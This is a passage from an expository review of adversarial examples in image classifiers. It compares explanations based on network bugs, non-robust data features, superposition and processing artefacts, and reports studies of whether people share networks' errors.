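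Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these examples. The new network labelled only 2.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly and gave the shifted label to 75.9%, so it had learned to call deer dogs, as one would expect from the visible shapes. Engstrom and colleagues note that this also counts against Wallace's explanation. The labels agreed with the first network's outputs here too, yet the new network did not recover what the first had learned, so something in the standard perturbations must have made the difference.

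Even the standard attack gave weaker results in Nakkiran's experiment than in the original. When Nakkiran limited the largest change to any single number in the image, the new network gave the correct label for 23.7% of test photographs and the shifted label for 40.4%. When he limited the Euclidean size of the whole change, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Non-robust features had a real effect in both cases, since a network that used only visible shapes would rarely give the correct label, but they outweighed the visible features only under the Euclidean limit.

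Nakkiran also built a case in which overfitting to noise clearly causes the adversarial errors. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight random variation in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where white is +1 and black is −1, a simple rule could tell the two apart even if an attacker changed every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to reverse its classification of almost every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. To fit the wrong labels, the first network had to bend the boundary between its two classes sharply around individual pictures, which also brought the boundary close to the other pictures.

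Engstrom and colleagues accepted both findings and replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from features. They argued that fixing bugs will not remove the examples that do.

### Sorting attacks by their cause

Nakkiran's result raised the question of how many ordinary adversarial examples are bugs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, developed a way to measure this. They call an adversarial example an adversarial bug if it does not work by adding or removing features of the data. To identify such bugs, they train four copies of the attacked network, with the same design and procedure but different random starting weights, and average their outputs. Copies of this kind usually end up with very similar boundaries between classes. If an altered picture changes the averaged output a great deal, the attack has probably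 altered features that all the networks use. If the output barely changes, the attack has exploited a weakness of the one network. The score for an altered picture is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y_{src},\,y_{adv}}}$$

where $\tilde f$ is the average of the copies, $x_{src}$ the original picture and $x_{adv}$ the altered one. $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two outputs are identical and grows as they diverge. The divisor $\rho$ (unrelated to the $\rho$ in the definition of usefulness) is the average distance between the outputs for two unaltered pictures from the classes concerned. For a deer altered to pass as a dog, a score of 1 means that the copies' outputs changed as much as they would between a real deer and a real dog. A score near 0 indicates a bug.

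The score treats transfer as a sign of features, so Crawford and colleagues needed evidence that did not assume this. They repeated the training experiment on CIFAR-10 with random target labels. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples labelled 62.0% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 11.3% for one trained on Nakkiran's non-transferring kind, which is hardly better than the 10% expected from guessing. They also flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered pictures at random. After these changes, 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label, while 85.7% of the non-transferring ones went back to the label of the original picture.

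They then scored the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The proportion that were bugs depended heavily on how much the attacker could change each pixel value. A change of 1/255 is one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file.

| Largest change to any number | Photographs still labelled correctly | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
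| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

So most of the faintest successful attacks exploited bugs, and almost none of the stronger ones did. These percentages are shares of successful attacks, which are far more common at 3/255 than at 1/255. As a share of all photographs, attacks that exploit bugs therefore first rise from roughly a fifth to nearly two fifths, then almost disappear. Bugs still exist at 8/255, where Nakkiran's search succeeded 98.6% of the time. The standard attack follows the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and it mostly alters real features once the permitted change is large enough. The cut-off of 0.10 is somewhat arbitrary. A stricter cut-off of 0.01 lowers the share of successful attacks that exploited bugs at 1/255 to 23.1%, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between bugs and features.

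I think the best reason to distinguish the two weaknesses is that a training method can reduce one without reducing the other. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights whose loss stays low even if the weights change a little. It reduced the share of bugs among successful attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under that attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But it did not make the features more robust. The smallest perturbation that altered them had an average Euclidean size of 0.38 with or without the method. Adversarial training, which helped against both weaknesses, raised that size to 1.61.

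Crawford and colleagues also offer a different explanation of why training on robustified pictures protects so poorly. When they repeated that experiment, accuracy under attacks of 8/255 was 61.6% after adversarial training but 2.0% after ordinary training on robustified pictures. If robustifying the pictures had removed the non-robust features and left the bugs, most of the successful attacks should have been bugs, but only 9.6% scored below 0.10. Non-robust features had apparently come back, perhaps because a robust network's robust features are partly made of fragile ones, which then end up in the robustified pictures. If so, the poor protection is not evidence of a further weakness outside the data, contrary to Li and colleagues' interpretation.

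The score relies on copies of a network learning similar boundaries, and Crawford and colleagues warn that this will not happen for some designs and tasks. The copies also share a training set, so a chance pattern in the data that all of them had learned would look like a feature. The published results cover only small photographs and images of house numbers, and the proportions could be different for larger networks.

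### Too many features for the space

One proposed explanation for how a faint pattern changes a network's answer is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer that produces 20 numbers has 20 dimensions, and it can represent each feature as a direction in that space. Up to 20 directions can all be at right angles, in which case activating one feature doesn't affect the others. With 100 features, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates some others. This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, where only a few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many features so that their small effects on one target feature add up.

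A two-dimensional example shows the effect of crowding. Suppose $n$ features are represented by arrows of length 1, spaced at equal angles around a point, and one feature is active. The smallest push that makes a neighbouring feature equally active has length $\sin(\pi/n)$, which is 0.50 for six features and 0.26 for twelve. Doubling the number of features from six to twelve in the same space therefore roughly halves the push an attacker needs.

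*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea in toy models, very small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when the features are rarely active, so Gorton and Lewis could control the crowding by changing how often each feature occurred. The networks became more vulnerable as crowding increased, except for a dip in vulnerability when features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the crowding. Some networks trained this way were more robust than their crowding would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

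Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the attacks themselves. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. One can therefore recompute the right answer after every perturbation and be certain that the network is wrong. The network has to squeeze the evidence through fewer numbers than there are classes. To turn class $j$ into class $k$ with the smallest Euclidean change, an attacker should choose

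$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ contains the weights that compress the input, and $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the directions the network uses to read out the two classes. Evidence for a third, unrelated class should therefore change too if its direction leans towards either of them. Standard attacks, which do not use this formula, came very close to it. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the match was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

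The same experiments suggest one reason attacks transfer between networks. Correlations in the data influence which features a network places close together, so networks trained on similar data tend to arrange their features similarly. As the arrangements in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%.

Evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet count a real network's features or control how much superposition it has. Gorton and Lewis used existing versions of the image network ResNet18 that had gone through adversarial training of different strengths. On each version they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to reconstruct a layer's numbers from a small number of active features. The reconstructions were better for the more robust versions, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.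 They could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training may make a network discard fine detail. That could make its layers easier to reconstruct and the network harder to fool, even if lower superposition isn't the reason for its robustness. They also found that strong attacks activated 2.8 times as many features in the last group of layers as ordinary pictures did, which fits the idea that many small interferences add up.

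Stevinson and colleagues report that attacks on image classifiers trained on four photo datasets have the structure their theory predicts. For the main tests they inserted a narrow layer to force the classes together, though they also studied a version without it. Crowding also occurs in standard networks. ResNet-18 computes its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 numbers, so the classes cannot all have directions at right angles. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 are vulnerable even though 512 numbers leave plenty of room for its ten classes. Crowded features in earlier layers might explain this, or there might be a different cause. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

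### Several causes in one network

The evidence supports several causes, and a single network can suffer from more than one. Overfitted noise can produce adversarial errors, as the black and white pictures show, but in that case the labels were wrong and the network was trained until it had memorised them. The best evidence for flaws in one network is that some adversarial examples neither transfer to other networks nor teach a new network anything, and that a change in training can remove many of them while leaving the features as fragile as before. The shifted-label experiment gives the strongest support for patterns in the data, since three groups have now found that networks can learn correct labels from pictures whose visible content points to the wrong ones.

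Superposition concerns how a network stores what it has learned, so it doesn't compete directly with these causes. It might be how useful patterns become fragile. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial pictures because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test this. The evidence that superposition causes vulnerability is strong in toy models, where researchers can change how crowded the features are and see vulnerability change as a result, but it is circumstantial in real networks.

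The developers of a sign classifier could start diagnosing an adversarial error by checking whether it transfers to other networks. Suppose a faint perturbation makes the classifier label a stop sign as "yield". The developers train four more copies from different random starting weights and test them on the same picture. If all four classify it as "stop", the fault is probably specific to the first network, and retraining it or comparing copies may deal with the error. If they also classify it as "yield", the networks have probably learned the same fragile pattern, whether or not one regards it as an artefact, and another copy trained on the same photographs would probably learn it too.

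## Could some of these errors be artefacts?

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) warns against concluding too soon that a fragile pattern belongs to the objects in the photographs because several networks learn it. The pattern could instead be an artefact, which is a systematic, reproducible pattern produced by the interaction of a processing method with the world. Buckner thinks the debate has overlooked this possibility by considering only random noise and real signal.

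A pattern that isn't noise doesn't necessarily belong to the object, because processing a signal can also create regular patterns. These patterns can carry information and still mislead people who don't know where they come from. A deep neural network processes a photograph through many layers, so some of the non-robust features it relies on may be patterns of this kind. If they are, we need to know the origin of each before deciding whether to use it, since discarding them all would waste information and trusting them all would lead to mistakes.

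Buckner considers it possible, "perhaps even likely", that image classifiers produce useful artefacts, and he argues that this needs research. He does not claim to have found such an artefact, or that adversarial errors are harmless. A car that drives past a stop sign is equally dangerous whether the wrong label came from an artefact or from noise.

### Patterns that a method creates

Buckner's simplest example of an artefact is a lens flare, the streak or ring that a bright light leaves on a photograph. The flare gives some information about the light's position and strength. But its shape and colour depend as much on the lens as on the light, and nothing in the scene looked like the flare. Photographers know how flares arise, so they don't mistake them for objects in the scene.

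The Doppler effect can mislead a listener in a similar way. A moving train squeezes the sound waves in front of it and stretches those behind it. If the horn sounds at 400 hertz and the train travels at a tenth of the speed of sound, someone on the platform hears about 444 hertz as it approaches and 364 hertz as it moves away. A listener who had never heard of the effect would conclude that the horn itself changes pitch. Understanding the effect makes it possible to work out the train's speed from what the listener hears, and weather forecasters use the same effect to measure the speed of approaching rain.

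Early neural networks for generating pictures often covered them with a faint checkerboard, an artefact of how the networks enlarge an image. They build a large picture from a small grid of numbers by spreading each number over a patch of the next, larger grid, in a step called deconvolution. If each patch is three points wide and the next one starts two points further along, every other point lies in two patches and the points between them in only one, so the network tends to paint alternate points more heavily. In two dimensions, this uneven overlap looks like a checkerboard. Developers choose the distance between patches, called the stride, and it has nothing to do with the objects in the picture.

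Buckner notes that the checkerboard can still contain useful information about where the edges of objects typically lie. Once researchers had traced the pattern to the stride and its interaction with the data, they could reduce it. One remedy is to enlarge the grid first and then apply an ordinary filter, which covers all the points evenly.

### The Gibbs phenomenon

The Gibbs phenomenon appears when a sum of smooth waves is used to approximate a signal with a sudden jump. Its size can be calculated exactly, and it is the example closest to what might happen inside a network.

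Take a square wave, a signal that stays at 1 for half of each period, drops to −1 for the other half, and then jumps back. Its approximation with $n$ smooth waves, called a partial Fourier sum, is

$$S_n(t) = \frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sin\big(2\pi(2k-1)t\big)}{2k-1}$$

where $t$ is the time since an upward jump, measured in periods. A sum of smooth waves can't jump, so it climbs steeply instead, rises past 1 and then ripples around it. The highest point comes at $t = 1/(4n)$.

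| Number of waves | Highest value | Distance from the jump, in periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.273 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1.182 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 1.179 | 0.01 |
| 125 | 1.179 | 0.002 |

More waves bring the peak closer to the jump, but they don't bring its height down to 1. To see why, put $t = 1/(4n)$ into the formula and write $u_k$ for $(2k-1)\pi/(2n)$:

$$S_n\!\left(\frac{1}{4n}\right) = \frac{2}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sin u_k}{u_k}\cdot\frac{\pi}{n}$$

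The sum on the right adds the areas of $n$ strips, each of width $\pi/n$, under the curve $\sin(u)/u$ between 0 and $\pi$. Using more waves makes the strips narrower, and their total area approaches the area under the curve, about 1.852. The peak therefore approaches $2/\pi$ times 1.852, or about 1.18. The overshoot of 0.18 is about 9% of the jump from −1 to 1.

The overshoot can't be noise, since everyone who repeats the calculation gets the same result. It also shows where the signal jumps, to within 0.2% of a period when 125 waves are used. But someone who took the overshoot's peak as the signal's height would get 1.18, although the signal never rises above 1.

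Mathematicians understand what causes the overshoot, so they can largely correct it. A method called sigma approximation shrinks the contribution of each wave, and shrinks the highest-frequency waves most. This makes the overshoot much smaller, although too much smoothing also blurs the jump.

The same artefact occurs in medical images. According to *A Brief Survey on No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Methods*, magnetic resonance scans can show lines parallel to a sharp change in the signal, mainly because the scanner took too few samples. The lines indicate a real boundary nearby, but the patient's body contains no such lines.

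### One artefact, two purposes

The overshoot may help with one task and harm another. Suppose a doctor approximates a recording of the heart's electrical signal with a limited number of waves. The overshoots may help the doctor measure heart rate, because they accentuate the sudden changes between phases of a beat. But they could cause a serious mistake if the doctor is measuring the voltage to set a pacemaker, because a jump from 0 to 1 millivolt would appear to reach about 1.09 millivolts.

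Buckner admits that this makes artefacts hard to define. Information scientists often define them as unwanted features introduced by processing, so whether something is an artefact depends on what people want. Buckner mentions the lens flares in J. J. Abrams's first *Star Trek* film. Abrams wanted them, to suggest a future too bright for the camera to contain, so they aren't artefacts on this definition. Identical flares in a holiday photograph would be artefacts if the photographer didn't want them.

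The difficulty is smaller if we distinguish between where a pattern comes from and whether anyone wants it. The overshoot in the heart signal comes from the limited number of waves, whatever the doctor plans to do with the recording. A doctor who knows this can predict when the overshoot will appear and what would change it. Whether it matters then depends on what the recording is for. Buckner's general argument requires only an account of where the pattern comes from, and the definition used here is based on that account.

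Even so, it isn't always clear whether a pattern comes from the object or from the system detecting it. Many birds have a fourth type of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, so two patches of plumage that look equally dull to a person may look very different to a bird. The contrast depends partly on the bird's eye, as a flare depends on the lens. But the two patches do reflect light differently, and Buckner is willing to call the colours real. People might likewise fail to see a pattern that a network detects correctly, so a non-robust feature isn't an artefact just because nobody can see it.

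### Why test accuracy cannot decide

Checking whether a feature keeps predicting the right label on new photographs isn't enough to settle the question, and Buckner explains why with a puzzle from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it, and suppose the date is next New Year's Day. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two statements imply different colours for emeralds examined next year.

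Nearly everyone trusts the statement about green, and Goodman asked what justifies this. The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't settle the question, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the date or green after it) would need a date to define "green". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because we are used to it. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a more hopeful answer, that evolution shaped human senses to pick out similarities that helped our ancestors survive. This gives us some reason to trust the features that seem natural to us, but it doesn't rule out others. Quine expected mature sciences to replace our ordinary sense of similarity with whatever classifications worked best.

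Like the emeralds examined so far, a network's test photographs can fit two different rules equally well. Suppose a car's camera sharpens its images in a way that leaves a faint bright line around every stop sign. In all the training and test photographs, this line predicts the label "stop" as well as the octagonal shape does. Stop signs appear without the line only when the manufacturer switches to a camera that doesn't add it. A person would automatically rely on the shape, because human vision picks out shapes. Ordinary training doesn't favour the shape, and test accuracy is the same whichever feature the network uses.

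Relying only on features that people recognise would avoid some of these mistakes, but it could also make predictions less accurate. Buckner's main example is protein folding, the way a chain of amino acids settles into a stable shape. The network AlphaFold won a competition for predicting these shapes the first time it entered, ahead of human experts. Later work suggested that networks may succeed by detecting "interaction fingerprints", complicated patterns spread along the whole chain. Buckner speculates that these resemble the features that make image classifiers vulnerable. If so, a biologist who refused to use any feature that people can't grasp might lose the best predictions available.

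### Telling artefacts from patterns

Buckner's remedy begins with sorting the features that networks learn. Researchers would first check whether a feature reliably predicts anything, which standard tests on new data can show within their limits. If it does, they would check whether people can recognise it, because people can judge whether to trust familiar features such as ears or wheels. If nobody can recognise it, they would ask whether it is an inherent pattern in the data or an artefact. Goh's distinction between two kinds of non-robust feature, ensembles and containments, is an early step in this sorting. Buckner would keep the ensembles, which combine many weak patterns, and drop the containments, because a more useful feature could always replace them.

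Researchers would also look for the conditions that produce each kind of feature, such as the number of layers or the training method, just as they traced the checkerboard to the stride. They could then use triangulation, a method from sociology. Sociologists have no fully trustworthy way to measure many of the things they study, so they investigate the same question with several methods and give more weight to answers that recur. Similarly, researchers could train many networks with different designs and settings on the same data. A feature that appears in all of them would be less likely to be an artefact of one method.

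Li and colleagues' comparison of four training methods was a test of this kind. A researcher who varied only the design of networks trained with labels would have kept finding the same non-robust features and might have called them real, whereas one who also varied the training method, as Li and colleagues did, would have begun to suspect an artefact. Buckner anticipates this problem, pointing out that we don't know which choices to vary unless we already know which ones produce an artefact.

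The Gibbs phenomenon shows how approximations can agree and still be wrong. Suppose researchers who had never heard of it tried to find the height of a square wave by approximating it with 25, 50 and then 125 smooth waves. They would get about 1.18 each time and might confidently conclude that this was the true height. Every partial sum shares the artefact, so comparing the sums can't reveal it. The researchers would need a method that doesn't add up smooth waves, such as measuring the signal directly. Similarly, if every available scan came from scanners that take too few samples, every network trained on those scans might learn the lines that appear beside sharp boundaries. The networks would then agree on lines that came from the scanners rather than the patients.

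Disagreement between methods can be misleading too. If only one network design could detect a real pattern, triangulation would make that pattern look like an artefact, just as a panel of human observers would wrongly dismiss plumage colours that only birds can see.

Buckner also suggests looking at what happens when someone intervenes. When he was staying in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged blind spot that moves across the field of vision. He had auras nowhere else in the country, so while he was there an aura perfectly predicted that he was in the forest. But medicine that stopped the aura would not have changed the trees. By contrast, if biologists could alter an interaction fingerprint and the protein then folded as predicted, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint was real.

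This test is more useful for proteins than for photographs. Editing the shape of a deer's ears in a picture doesn't turn the deer into a dog, yet nobody thinks the ears are an artefact, so getting the same result for fine texture doesn't show that the texture is one. For a classifier, it makes more sense to change how the picture is made. The developers could photograph the same stop sign with another camera, or with sharpening turned off, and check whether the feature disappears. Buckner warns that some sciences may have to manage with weaker evidence than a successful intervention.

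### Is superposition an artefact?

A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, and the resulting interference seems to fit the definition of an artefact well. Stevinson and colleagues argue that vulnerability can be a byproduct of the way networks compress information, but they do not compare the interference with an artefact. We infer that comparison from their experiments and can check it against each part of the definition.

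An artefact has to be systematic and reproducible. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of image classifiers and trained them on CIFAR-10 five times, from different random starting weights. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the pattern of interference between classes was almost identical in every network, with a correlation of 0.99 between runs. With ten dimensions, the correlation was still 0.80. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tended to end up close together.

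These errors must also come partly from the network's processing. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the perturbation lowered the network's score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship", though the picture contained neither. Stevinson and colleagues used the weights of the last layer to predict such side effects on unrelated classes. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.89 with the actual side effects when the network's narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The training photographs were the same, so the difference came from how tightly the network had to compress them.

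The data also affect how features interfere. In the artificial task, networks trained on unrelated inputs arranged their features differently in each run. When the data linked all the classes in a cycle, so that neighbouring classes often occurred together, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way every time. The interference therefore depends on both the method and the world, as the definition of an artefact requires.

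It is less clear that the interference is useful. A slightly raised score for "dog" on a picture of a cat reflects a real resemblance, so it probably carries some information. But Stevinson and colleagues regard it as an open question whether networks use interference or merely suppress it. Interference could be an artefact even if it isn't useful, but Buckner's warning about what is lost by discarding artefacts applies only to useful ones.

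The clearest results also come from networks that the narrow layer had made much less accurate. With two dimensions, the classifiers labelled 58.7% of test photographs correctly, compared with 89.3% with ten. In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues removed the narrow layer and increased weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation for side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A common training setting can therefore produce the same kind of interference, at least in this network.

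If superposition is an artefact, it will be hard to expose by triangulation. Networks of many designs have to compress what they learn, and those trained on similar data are likely to compress it in similar ways. A fragile pattern could then appear in all of them and cause errors in each without being a property of the objects in the photographs. Transfer between networks rules out a quirk of one network, but it doesn't distinguish a shared artefact from a real pattern.

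### Can there be a theory of artefacts?

HLRS's *The strangest error*, an unsigned blog post from the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, gives a reason to think that the theory of artefacts Buckner asks for is impossible. Such a theory would have to predict a network's artefacts without running the network. According to the post, only the trained network picks out these particular patterns, and no other method can be expected to find the same ones. A theory that could do so would amount to a justified general rule for telling "green" from "grue". If Goodman's riddle has no solution, there can be no such rule, and therefore no such theory.

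A theory of artefacts does not have to solve Goodman's riddle first. Researchers explained the checkerboard pattern by the stride and could predict when it would appear, and they had no solution to the riddle. Every science generalises from past cases without one. If the lack of a solution ruled out a theory of artefacts, it would also rule out the theory of lens flares that opticians already have.

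The objection is stronger against a complete list of one network's artefacts. To predict the side effects of an attack, Stevinson and colleagues needed the weights of the trained network, so their formula doesn't remove the need to train it. Still, when the data in their artificial task linked all the classes in a cycle, the data largely determined how any network would arrange its features. A theory might therefore predict what kinds of artefact to expect under which conditions, but the details would have to be measured in each network. HLRS expects new errors to appear whenever developers remove old ones. It also reports that the philosophers Rathkopf and Heinrichs think we may have to learn to live with strange errors, the kind a competent person would not make.

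In a later paper, *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) responds to critics who see adversarial examples as proof that networks have no real intelligence. He thinks these critics often compare machines with an exaggerated picture of human ability, a bias he calls anthropofabulation. He argues that if the features behind adversarial examples do predict labels in natural data, a network's classification of such an example is not necessarily a mistake. In that case, we should no more fault a network for detecting features people miss than we fault Einstein for seeing things in equations that others did not. Buckner adds that the practical threat to security remains, and he leaves a full investigation of adversarial examples to other work.

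A network's intelligence and its reliability are separate questions, and the argument about intelligence doesn't make the wrong label on a stop sign acceptable. In the 2020 paper, Buckner says that there is usually no fact about what an adversarial image "really" shows. That is plausible for meaningless patterns that a computer has generated from scratch. It is much less plausible for the altered photograph of a panda, and it is false for a real stop sign with stickers on it. The network may have detected a pattern that goes with another sign in its training data, but its label is still wrong because drivers have to stop there.

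### What to do about each cause

The cause of a failure affects how to fix it and how much to trust a measured failure rate. Suppose three sign classifiers each misread one sign in 100, and a car accepts any label that at least two of them give. If each error comes from a quirk of one network and the quirks are unrelated, two or more networks will misread the same sign about three times in 10,000. Voting or averaging then removes most of the errors. This works less well against an attacker who can study the whole system and search for a perturbation that fools two networks at once.

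If the errors come from a pattern that all three networks have learned, the networks may misread exactly the same signs, and the vote would then still be wrong once in 100. To prevent this, the developers would have to change the photographs or the training method, for example by using adversarial training, or add information that doesn't depend on the pattern, such as a map of known stop signs. This applies whether the pattern is inherent in the data or an artefact.

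Whether a pattern is inherent or an artefact matters when conditions change. An inherent pattern should last as long as the objects stay the same, but an artefact can also change when someone replaces the camera, the image software or the network's design. A failure rate measured with one camera may therefore not hold for another, even on the same roads. Until the developers know where a fragile feature comes from, they only have evidence that it works under the conditions they have tested.

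Once developers know that an error is an artefact, they can correct the artefact or use it. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, the interference disappeared when the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial example. A real network without superposition would have to be bigger or store less, because, as Gorton and Lewis point out, superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one. Developers who can't accept either could still use the interference to decide what to test. The weights of the last layer show which classes lie closest together. If "stop" and "yield" are among them, developers could test the network on photographs of those signs in snow, at dusk and with stickers before the car goes on the road.

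## Do networks make mistakes that no human would make?

People who supervise a machine tend to look for its mistakes where they would make mistakes themselves. A doctor who checks a network's diagnoses will probably spend longer on a blurred scan than on a clear one. This works if the network also makes more mistakes on blurred scans, but if it fails on clear ones, the doctor may miss those mistakes.

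Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that many of our safeguards depend on long experience with human error. Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation. We have no such experience with networks, so it matters how closely their failures resemble ours.

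### Can adversarial examples fool people?

The altered panda still looks like a panda to everyone, but adversarial perturbations might have a small effect on people that shows up when the task is harder. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed perturbations that made ten image networks confuse two classes, such as cats and dogs, first blurring each picture roughly as the human eye does. Then 38 people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and pressed a button to choose between the two classes. As a control, some pictures carried the perturbation upside down, which kept its strength but almost never fooled the networks.

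People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, people had to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog". They picked the target class more than half the time, so the perturbation did more than make the picture harder to see.

These perturbations were large enough to notice, changing each number in the picture by up to 32 on a scale of 255, or by up to 40 when neither answer was correct. People with unlimited time generally still saw the original object. But in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), people with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs had an error rate of 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with its upside-down version. Part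 of the effect may therefore come from large perturbations covering up important details.

Veerabadran and colleagues later tested much fainter perturbations with no time limit. They showed people two versions of the same picture side by side, say of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. One version was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. Since both showed the same omelette, its content gave no reason to prefer either. When no pixel value changed by more than 2 out of 255, people chose the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had not been used to compute the perturbations chose it on 85.3%.

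The bias was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. If an observer follows the perturbation on some trials and guesses on the rest, then people followed it on 4 trials in 100 and the network on about 71. People seem to respond to some of the fragile patterns that networks use, but so weakly that a supervisor who looked at an altered stop sign would still see a stop sign.

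### Can people predict a network's answer?

A supervisor might be able to predict a network's mistakes even if they would never make them. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this in eight experiments with 1,800 people. In most of the experiments, participants had to guess how a machine had labelled pictures. Many of the pictures were patterns that a computer had generated from scratch and that a network labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". When choosing between the network's label and a random one, participants picked the network's label 74% of the time. When choosing among 48 labels, 88% of participants matched the network more often than expected by chance.

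Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that the 88% is a share of people and doesn't show how often each person matched the network. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average, so anyone with at least two matches counted as agreeing with the network. By this method, even blindfolded people would show 45% agreement. Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average percentage of pictures on which a person matched the network.

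| What people had to choose | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random label | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| One of 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| One of eight pictures resembling television static | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Wrong digit that a network saw in an altered digit | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Network's label or a random one, for photographs altered in one corner | 73.5% | 50% |
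| Network's label or a random one, for altered 3D objects | 59.6% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues also suspected that people were guessing from superficial features. For example, the network labelled a pattern containing a bright orange curve "volcano", which is the obvious choice if the other labels are random. The researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, all of which can contain an orange curve. Over ten such pictures, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. With new static-like pictures that the researchers generated, agreement fell to chance.

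Zhou and Firestone asked whether people can pick a network's answer more often than chance, and for most of their pictures people could. A supervisor needs to know how much more often. Someone picking the network's answer from 48 labels would be wrong nine times in ten, and a classifier like GoogLeNet chooses from 1,000. The altered digits, the closest example here to a misread speed limit, produced one of the weakest results. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda.

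Participants in these experiments also knew that the network had given surprising answers. Someone checking a network in real use would first have to work out which pictures it had got wrong. Practice might help, since participants improved over the eight trials with static-like pictures, though some may have been ruling out pictures they had already chosen.

### Do people and networks fail on the same items?

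The experiments so far used pictures built to fool networks. For ordinary failures, researchers can give people and networks the same items and compare which ones they get wrong. The difficulty is that two observers who are usually right will agree on most items even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a measure they call error consistency. It uses Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters:

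$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two observers' accuracies, $c_{obs}$ is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{exp}$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means that the observers' mistakes overlap only as much as chance predicts, and a kappa of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items.

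Suppose two observers are each right on 90 items out of 100. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Each observer makes ten mistakes, four of them on items the other also gets wrong, compared with one expected by chance.

Geirhos and colleagues showed ten people pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance in which images two observers get wrong, averaged 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and the network ResNet-50. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored 0.08, so better networks' errors had not become more like people's on these pictures. More accurate networks did fail more like people on silhouettes, but slightly less like people on ordinary photographs.

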